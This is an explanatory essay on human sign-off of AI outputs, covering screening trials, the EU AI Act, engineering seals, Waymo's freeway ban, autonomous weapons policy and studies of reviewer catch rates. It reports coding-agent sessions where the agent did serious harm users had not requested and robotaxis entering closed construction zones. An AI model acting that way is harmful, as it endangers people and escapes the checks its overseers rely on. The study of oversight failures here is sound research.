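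Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which doctors generally want to find early. Interval cancers are a better test, since a method that finds dangerous tumours sooner should leave fewer to appear later. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they could. The trial therefore shows that the method was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reports the 12% as a reduction.

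The design also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. The researchers used one AI system and one make of scanner, and most of the radiologists were experienced, so a programme with different equipment or newer staff might get different results. But a German study of 463,094 women had broadly similar results. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists there found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women either way.

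A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, though the trial is sometimes cited as a case for letting AI read scans alone. Gommers says the results don't support replacing radiologists. The researchers told the radiologists to recall any woman whose scan was in roughly the top 1% for risk, unless it was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group. Recalling the other 400 would have raised the total number of recalls by more than a third.

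Scans with a low score did not get a second reading, because they are unlikely to show cancer and a second radiologist would seldom find anything to correct. This applies the cost rule to the second sign-off instead of the first, and it saved more than 48,000 readings.

### Two people for one face

The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach to remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Once its high-risk rules apply in December 2027, an organisation will not be allowed to act on an identification until two people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover checking that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks.

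Human checks are worthwhile because even a face-recognition system with a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a football club has permission to compare 60,000 spectators' faces with photographs of 200 violent fans it has banned. The system wrongly matches one innocent spectator in 1,000, which produces 60 false alerts. Ten banned fans turn up, and the system spots nine of them, so 87% of its 69 alerts are wrong. If two people each spend a minute checking every alert, the work takes a little over two hours of staff time in total, and security staff avoid confronting dozens of innocent people.

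If one checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, six innocent spectators get stopped. Two checkers who make independent mistakes would reduce that to fewer than one, on average. But both may wrongly confirm a spectator who closely resembles a banned fan, so the true figure will be between the two. The second person should at least not know what the first decided, and would do better with a different photograph or another fact, such as height. The Act's preamble suggests that the two people may come from different organisations and that one may be the system's operator, but it does not require them to use different evidence.

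A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows why that omission matters. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched an image from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. A detective had then shown six photographs to a security contractor for the shop, who picked out Williams. She had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. Two people had confirmed the match, but neither had independent evidence. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from it.

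The Act's two-person rule might not have applied to a case like this even in Europe, because the police may be exempt from it. Separate provisions still forbid police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on such a match. But officers can decide how much more evidence they need, even though they can do a wrongly identified person more harm than a football club can.

### Plans under an engineer's seal

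Design work is the easiest safety-related output to sign off, because a design can't hurt anyone until someone builds or uses it. In the United States and Canada, authorities require a licensed engineer's seal on the plans for many structures. The engineer who seals them takes professional responsibility for the work and risks losing their licence if it is negligent.

A seal requires more than the four conditions for sign-off. The engineer must generally have prepared the plans or had "responsible charge" of them, which means directing and supervising the work, so stamping someone else's finished design isn't enough. An engineer who gives an AI system the loads, chooses the design method and checks the results can probably meet this standard, but one who buys a complete set of AI-generated drawings and reads them just before the deadline probably can't.

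The National Society of Professional Engineers considered a similar situation in an ethics opinion, Case 24-02. An engineer had used new AI-assisted software to draft plans and given them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the design, though it did not object to the software.

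Engineers can catch some AI errors with a quick calculation by hand. Suppose an AI system designs a roof beam that spans 6 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment is the load times the span squared, divided by 8, which gives 45 kilonewton-metres. If the drawings show 4.5, the engineer can spot the misplaced decimal point in less than a minute. But if the system left out the snow load of 5 kilonewtons per metre, the same calculation will give the same wrong answer. To get the correct figure of 67.5, the engineer has to check which loads the roof will carry.

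Changes made after the main review need the same care. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. During fabrication, the companies involved replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineers approved the revised drawings without recalculating the load, and two of them later lost their Missouri licences. An AI tool that simplifies a detail to make it cheaper could introduce the same kind of error without making the drawing look any less tidy.

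### Safety cases drafted by AI

A large installation such as an oil platform is too complex for one engineer to approve from drawings, so its operator may have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator there must accept the safety case before the operator can run the platform, and the operator remains responsible for safety afterwards.

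In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that nuclear companies submit for licences, with people reviewing and correcting the drafts. American nuclear rules require applicants to submit information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, however they produce it. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators advised companies in a joint paper on AI to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. By that standard, a system that formats a report needs much less scrutiny than one that decides which accidents the report analyses.

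Drafting is now much faster, but reading takes as long as it did. If an AI system produces a 600-page safety case overnight, a reviewer who needs five minutes a page will take 50 hours to read it, and her manager may well ask why the review takes so much longer than the writing.

AI could make it easier to produce a bad safety case, because a system trained on existing documents can describe an aircraft's hazards convincingly without anyone inspecting the aircraft. People can also produce a bad safety case without AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers and left more than 40% of the identified hazards open. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely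 as paperwork.

The reviewers should therefore list the hazards themselves before they read the draft, with help from people who operate and repair the equipment. They can then look for anything missing from the draft and trace its most important claims back to a test result or an inspection. An AI system can help find contradictions between chapters, but it can't detect that someone has moved a fuel pipe unless the records show it.

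### Waymo and approval of the system

A driverless car makes too many decisions, too quickly, for a person to approve each one. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, needs a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to carry passengers in the state without a driver. The permit approves the driving system as a whole, and crash statistics provide much of the evidence for that approval.

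Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars have been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's researchers matched the human crash data by vehicle type, road type and area to make the comparison fair, according to *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

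An independent study reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

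The comparison has limits. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars mostly kept to slower roads. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, though, the average may be close to the right comparison.

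Showing that a system is safe takes far more evidence when the harm is rare. RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Companies also keep updating their cars' software, so some of the miles driven are evidence about versions no longer in use.

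### California's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused the service in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the service in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

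The ban is compatible with the statistics. Waymo's cars had driven mostly on surface streets, so the human benchmark came mainly from those streets and is weak evidence about freeways. Crash counts also leave out cars that enter a closed lane and hit nobody. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo says the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. But people work on foot in those lanes, so the DMV had good reason to act before someone was killed.

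One objection to the ban is that passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead, who might be more likely to crash. If Waymo's overall record on freeways were good enough, the ban could lead to more deaths than it prevented. To support that argument, Waymo would need data on its freeway driving, including how often its cars enter closed lanes. It would still have to explain why it couldn't avoid a known hazard, for example by keeping its cars off any freeway with roadworks that night.

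The case also shows why regulators need reports of near misses as well as the number and rate of crashes. In Los Angeles, the number of crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The falling rate suggests that the system was improving, but the rising total matters to the city's hospitals. Neither figure would include a car that drove past a row of cones without crashing.

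One correction can fix a software fault in thousands of cars, but the correction needs testing. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for the earlier ones. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A person therefore decides whether the system may use freeways, although nobody approves each driving action.

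### Directive 3000.09

Weapons raise the same problem of time, but these systems are meant to do harm. Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

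The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, although many people believe it does. American officials have explained that the requirement can mean judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could therefore send an autonomous weapon to spend two hours destroying radar sites in a defined area without approving each target.

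Most of the directive's safeguards apply before a weapon is used. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need.

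The directive is a department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required the department to give notice of any changes within 30 days and to report regularly on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In early 2026 OpenAI published part of an agreement under which its AI would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. That promise is weaker than it may first appear, because the 2023 version of the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

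### Whether a person should approve each attack

The moral argument for human approval is that a person should take responsibility for a decision to kill someone. A machine can't understand what a death means, and nobody can hold it to account. This argument would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Critics reply that the commander who launches an autonomous weapon has already made the decision. That reply is convincing for an attack on a particular warship, but much less so if the weapon spends a day searching a town for people who match a description.

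The laws of war require judgment from attackers, who must distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A weapon may recognise a tank reliably, but deciding whether to attack one parked beside a school bus also requires weighing the harm to civilians, and the bus may have arrived after the commander gave the order. Another objection is that current AI systems are not reliable enough, as Anthropic argued in February 2026 when it refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons.

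The strongest argument against requiring approval is speed. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers the last two kilometres to a ship in about three seconds. Requiring a sailor to approve each defensive shot could get everyone aboard killed. An enemy can also jam a drone's radio link, which would make the drone useless if it needed human approval. And a country that keeps a person in every decision may lose to one that doesn't, though governments could also use that argument to justify removing almost any safeguard.

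Human approval under extreme time pressure may add little. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and little to go on except the system's mistaken classification. They approved the attack, and both airmen were killed. A better identification system or safer rules for when to fire would have been more useful than a second person's approval.

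The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. This proposal fits the differences in time and risk between attacks fairly well. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea can work within limits a commander sets in advance. An attack on people usually allows more time, and a mistake is irreversible, so a person should approve each attack. If a drone loses its link before approval arrives, it should break off the attack, even though the target may escape.

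## Whether the person signing catches errors

The argument for sign-off has three premises: the reviewer looks at the output, can tell when it is wrong, and will refuse it if it is. She stops an error only if all of these hold, so her catch rate is a product:

catch rate = chance she looks × chance she then recognises the error × chance she then refuses

If the person signing manages each of the three steps 80% of the time, she catches only 51% of errors. Skill at one step doesn't make up for failing at another, so even a doctor with 30 years' experience will miss every error in a file she doesn't open.

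### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic has tested all three steps at once. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the request did no damage.

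Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviews what a good automated check lets through may therefore add less than her own catch rate suggests, because the errors that reach her are often ones she would miss too.

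The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers worked in a test environment, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. The article also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, and a check that refused every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to one or the other and may have used them for different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

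In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They could be careless, or most of the requests could be harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they must be reading the plans. The 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because many of them probably just want something different.

### Whether reviewers look

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when someone answers many requests in a row and nearly all are harmless. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with this. Some people switch the requests off. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests bypassed.

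Reviewers also look less closely when their workload grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21.

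The number of pull requests at the company had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the work were reading everything as carefully as before, though an approval without comment can follow a careful reading.

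The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. One explanation is that the missing human reviews had never caught much. Another is that AI reviewers caught the errors instead, as the share of pull requests they checked rose from about 19% to 84%. Reverts are also a crude measure because, as He and colleagues warn, they miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The figures therefore rule out a sudden collapse in quality but don't show how many errors the human reviewers used to stop.

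Something similar has happened in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. By June 2026, the number of comments people made per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46% for code with no traceable use of AI. About 80% of the changes without traceable AI still got a formal review throughout, so a manager who counted only reviews would have missed the decline in comments.

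### Whether they can tell

Even a reviewer who looks at every output tends to miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did.

This rare-error effect makes review less productive as a system improves. Suppose an AI system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewer misses errors at the rates Wolfe found. In 10,000 outputs, she would catch 840 of 1,000 errors at the old rate, or one for every 12 outputs she read. At the new rate she would catch 70 of 100, or one for every 143. Customers are still better off, because 30 errors get past her instead of 160. But she has to read twelve times as many outputs to catch each error, and under the cost rule the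 review may no longer be worth doing.

Automation bias affects judgment as well as attention. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition that distinguishes two kinds of error. A recruiter makes an omission error if she overlooks a forged diploma because the screening tool didn't flag it, and a commission error if she rejects a good candidate because the tool wrongly recommended rejection.

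Commission errors, in which people follow wrong AI suggestions, can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

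Users would soon stop trusting a real product that made so many mistakes, so the figures may not apply in a hospital. But six months of correct output also builds trust, without an experimenter's help.

Clinicians did much better in a Chinese laboratory study of knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without it. The researchers chose at random who started with the AI. The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time without the AI and 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either alone.

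In the published results, the AI was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 assisted readings, and the clinicians still gave the right answer in 67% of those.

| Task | Reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a coding agent's commands | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 12 of the last 40 | 19.8% |
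| Rating mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 12 of the last 40 | 45.5% |
| Diagnosing torn knee ligaments | 40 clinicians | About 9% of readings | 67% |

These studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why the rates vary. The knee clinicians had some clear advantages. They were answering one specific question, they had the scan and the patient's history in front of them, and the researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes. A tester who sees a line of code between two other tasks has none of these advantages. An organisation can't assume its own reviewers will catch errors at the rate found in a study of different work, so it has to measure their rate itself.

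### Whether they refuse

Some reviewers accept an AI's wrong answer even though they can get the right one on their own. In the knee study, the AI was wrong in about 560 readings where the same clinician had been right without it. In 132 of these, almost a quarter, the clinician gave the wrong answer after seeing the AI's. These 132 errors made up 45.5% of all the mistakes clinicians made with the AI's help, though some clinicians may simply have been inconsistent from one reading to the next. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them. Asking signers is therefore a poor way to find out whether they defer to the AI.

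People may find it easier to overrule a machine than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, second readers' odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

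Refusing to sign off is useful only if the output was wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London made the opposite mistake with live facial recognition, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

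### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer who catches some errors but introduces others may make the AI's results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

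The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Adding AI improved people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations where people did better alone, but adding a person lowered the AI's performance by 0.54 where the AI did better alone. For example, in one set of experiments the AI identified 73% of birds correctly, people identified 81%, and together they identified 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

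Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reported on 420 papers about generative AI, which AI agents had found and analysed with little human involvement. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

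These averages don't show whether sign-off is worthwhile, because most of the experiments counted every mistake equally, while sign-off is meant to prevent serious ones. A reviewer could wrongly reject ten good quotes, stop one that would have bankrupted the firm, and still be worth her salary. But if the AI is better than she is at the whole task, she needs some other advantage, such as having visited the building or spoken to the customer.

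### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also found that because the policies are written as if people can, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

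He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. They would have to show that it suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and agencies could not use the algorithm without approval. This would have been a good test for Robodebt, where the fault was in the rule itself.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping, since the knee clinicians resisted two-thirds of the AI's errors. He also objected that no policy defined meaningful oversight, but Colorado now has a detailed definition. However, that definition doesn't cover how many errors the reviewer catches, so a company could satisfy every part of it with a reviewer who catches almost none.

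### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Organisations have many suggestions for improving weak human review, but much less evidence about which ones work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an overview of earlier research reviews, found that they mostly recommended remedies without pooling evidence on whether those remedies worked. Individual trials have tested some of these remedies.

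One remedy is for reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers in which this helped mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation before judging for themselves did worse than those who had no AI.

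*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, seems to contradict this. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. However, the AI alone scored 87%, so these clinicians gained more from following it than from resisting it. A hospital that wants the highest average score might reasonably show the AI's answer first. But sign-off is meant to catch the AI's errors, and the trainee teachers' results are more relevant to that.

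Reviewers take longer when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, because they have to do much of the work themselves. Radiologists in the MASAI trial were supposed to do this with every scan, but this added little work because they would have read the scans anyway. An insurance claims handler could do a shorter version by opening the claim and deciding whether to pay before she reads the AI's refusal letter.

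### Fewer and larger approvals

The gap between 3% of single requests and 39% of plans suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. The fall in refusals after 50 requests also supports asking less often. Neither finding proves that fewer approvals would catch more errors, because nobody randomly assigned users to approve plans or single commands.

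An agent may also not follow the plan a user approved. If a plan says "clean up old customer records", the user may approve it without knowing which records the agent will delete. She should therefore also approve the deletion itself, with the number of records shown on the screen.

Just bundling the same material into bigger pieces probably won't help. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, while written comments became less common.

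### Planted errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many she stops. If she stops 60 of 100, her true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If she stops 12 of 20, the range is about 40% to 80%. Software must block any planted error she approves, as it did in Anthropic's experiment, so that the test doesn't cause harm.

Planted errors may also improve review by making errors less rare. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags and notify the screener afterwards. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short training periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when targets became rare again. The volunteers searched pictures, so the method might work less well for contracts or refusal letters.

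Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the ones the system really makes. A reviewer who learns to spot planted spelling mistakes may catch all of them and still approve a letter with the wrong deadline. The best source of test errors is the organisation's record of errors that earlier reviewers missed.

### Time per item

Spending more time on each item doesn't guarantee better review. In the knee study, clinicians without sports medicine training took 16.1 seconds per scan without the AI and 8.9 with it, and their accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5%. The AI also misled them most often, on an average of 4.5 scans each, compared with 1.6 for the specialists, whose reading time barely changed. The clinicians without that training seem to have saved time by trusting the AI, even on some scans it got wrong.

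What the reviewer checks probably matters more than how long she takes. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. A timer that disables the "approve" button for 30 seconds makes her wait, but she can spend that time answering email, so a record of whether she opened the applicant's CV is better evidence of whether she checked.

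Time limits are most useful for planning. A reviewer with seven working hours can give 140 files three minutes each. If 400 arrive, her employer can hire two more reviewers, let the backlog grow or choose 260 files to leave without sign-off. If it does none of these, she will have about a minute for each file. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

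### Warnings and withheld answers

Telling reviewers when to be suspicious has had mixed results. The knee clinicians saw the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. They were still misled most often in a range where its confidence was only 25%.

A more elaborate warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Each physician assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A rating from other models can flag a confident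 but wrong answer from ChatGPT, which ChatGPT's own confidence score can't do.

Explanations are riskier because they can make a wrong answer more convincing, as they did in experiments Green cites. However, the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their average score if the AI is usually right, but they will also catch fewer of its errors.

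The system could also withhold the answers most likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the number of misled readings from 132 to 77. But clinicians would also have lost some useful corrections, so total mistakes would have fallen only from 290 to 265. The researchers chose the 16 scans using the same data they tested the idea on, so the benefit in practice could be smaller. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding answers helped when the person was better than the AI, but showing them all worked better when the AI was better.

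### Whether sign-off deters carelessness

Sign-off might prevent errors even if the signer catches few of them. Suppose employees use an AI system to draft letters, and 4% go out with an error when nobody signs them. If the employees know that a manager will read each letter, they check more carefully, and only 2% of the letters that reach her contain an error. If she catches 10% of those, 1.8% of all letters go out with an error. Sign-off has then prevented more than half of the errors, mostly because the employees checked more carefully. A test that planted errors in the letters she reads would measure her 10% catch rate but not the effect on the employees.

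Expecting questions from the signer can make people more careful only where someone prepares or checks the output first. For example, a consultant may look up her references if she expects a partner to ask about them. When a letter goes straight from the system to the signer, there is no such person, though the people who set up the system may take more care if they expect complaints from the signer.

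Sign-off can also have the opposite effect, if the employee skips her own check because the manager will do one. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of reverted changes didn't rise as human review declined, which suggests that the prospect of human review hadn't been keeping developers careful. But the prospect of AI review may have kept them just as careful.

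The possibility of a check can deter people even if nobody reads everything. Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported in 2011 that, in a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, letters threatening a possible audit led people to declare more income. An employer could have a manager read one in ten of its employees' letters, chosen at random, before they go out. The manager has to actually read them, though, because employees whose letters always come back approved will eventually work out that nobody is checking.

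## Who signs, and what they answer for

A signature can stop an error, if the signer checks the output and refuses a bad one, and it can record who answers for the output if it turns out to be wrong. These purposes often call for different people. A claims handler with the file open is well placed to notice that a refusal letter misreads the policy. But if the system misreads the same clause in every tenth letter, only someone more senior can withdraw the system or hire more handlers. An insurer should have the handler sign the letter and the head of claims sign the system approval, which also covers the number of letters each handler has to review.

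A company that only wants someone to blame has little reason to care whether the signer can stop a bad output. It can have a low-paid junior employee approve 300 outputs a day, and her name will be on the record when one of them goes wrong.

### What makes someone fit to sign

A fit signer meets five conditions. She can recognise a wrong output, and she has the authority to refuse it without being penalised. She is independent of whoever wants the output approved. She also has information beyond what the AI system provides, and enough time to use it. Nobody has counted which condition fails most often.

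| Category | Condition usually missing | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | Time | A doctor who spends about a second on each rejected claim |
| Published content | Information | An editor who doesn't know that a supplier used AI |
| Customer reliance | Independence | A partner who approves a report that the firm is waiting to invoice |
| Financial transactions | Authority | A clerk who would have to refuse an apparent order from the finance director |
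| Safety | Time | A missile crew with a minute to decide |

Competence is not in the table, although certificates and training records make it the easiest condition to document. Most of the signers in these cases were qualified. An organisation would learn more about whether its signers are fit for the role by asking how many minutes they have for each output, when one of them last refused to approve one, and what happened to that person afterwards.

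Pay can affect independence in less obvious ways than a salesperson's commission does. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models radiologists who are paid per report and so gain from a rule requiring their report on every scan. This needn't bias how they read a scan, but a hospital shouldn't ask only its radiologists whether the rule is necessary.

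### Article 26 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act covers some of these conditions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include time and information, though the article doesn't list either. It also doesn't mention independence, so a sales director could oversee a system that approves her own department's customers.

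The duty falls on the organisation, not the employee it chooses. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Like most of the high-risk rules, Article 26 will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies asked to show who oversees a system often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. But a chart can't show that a reviewer has ever stopped anything.

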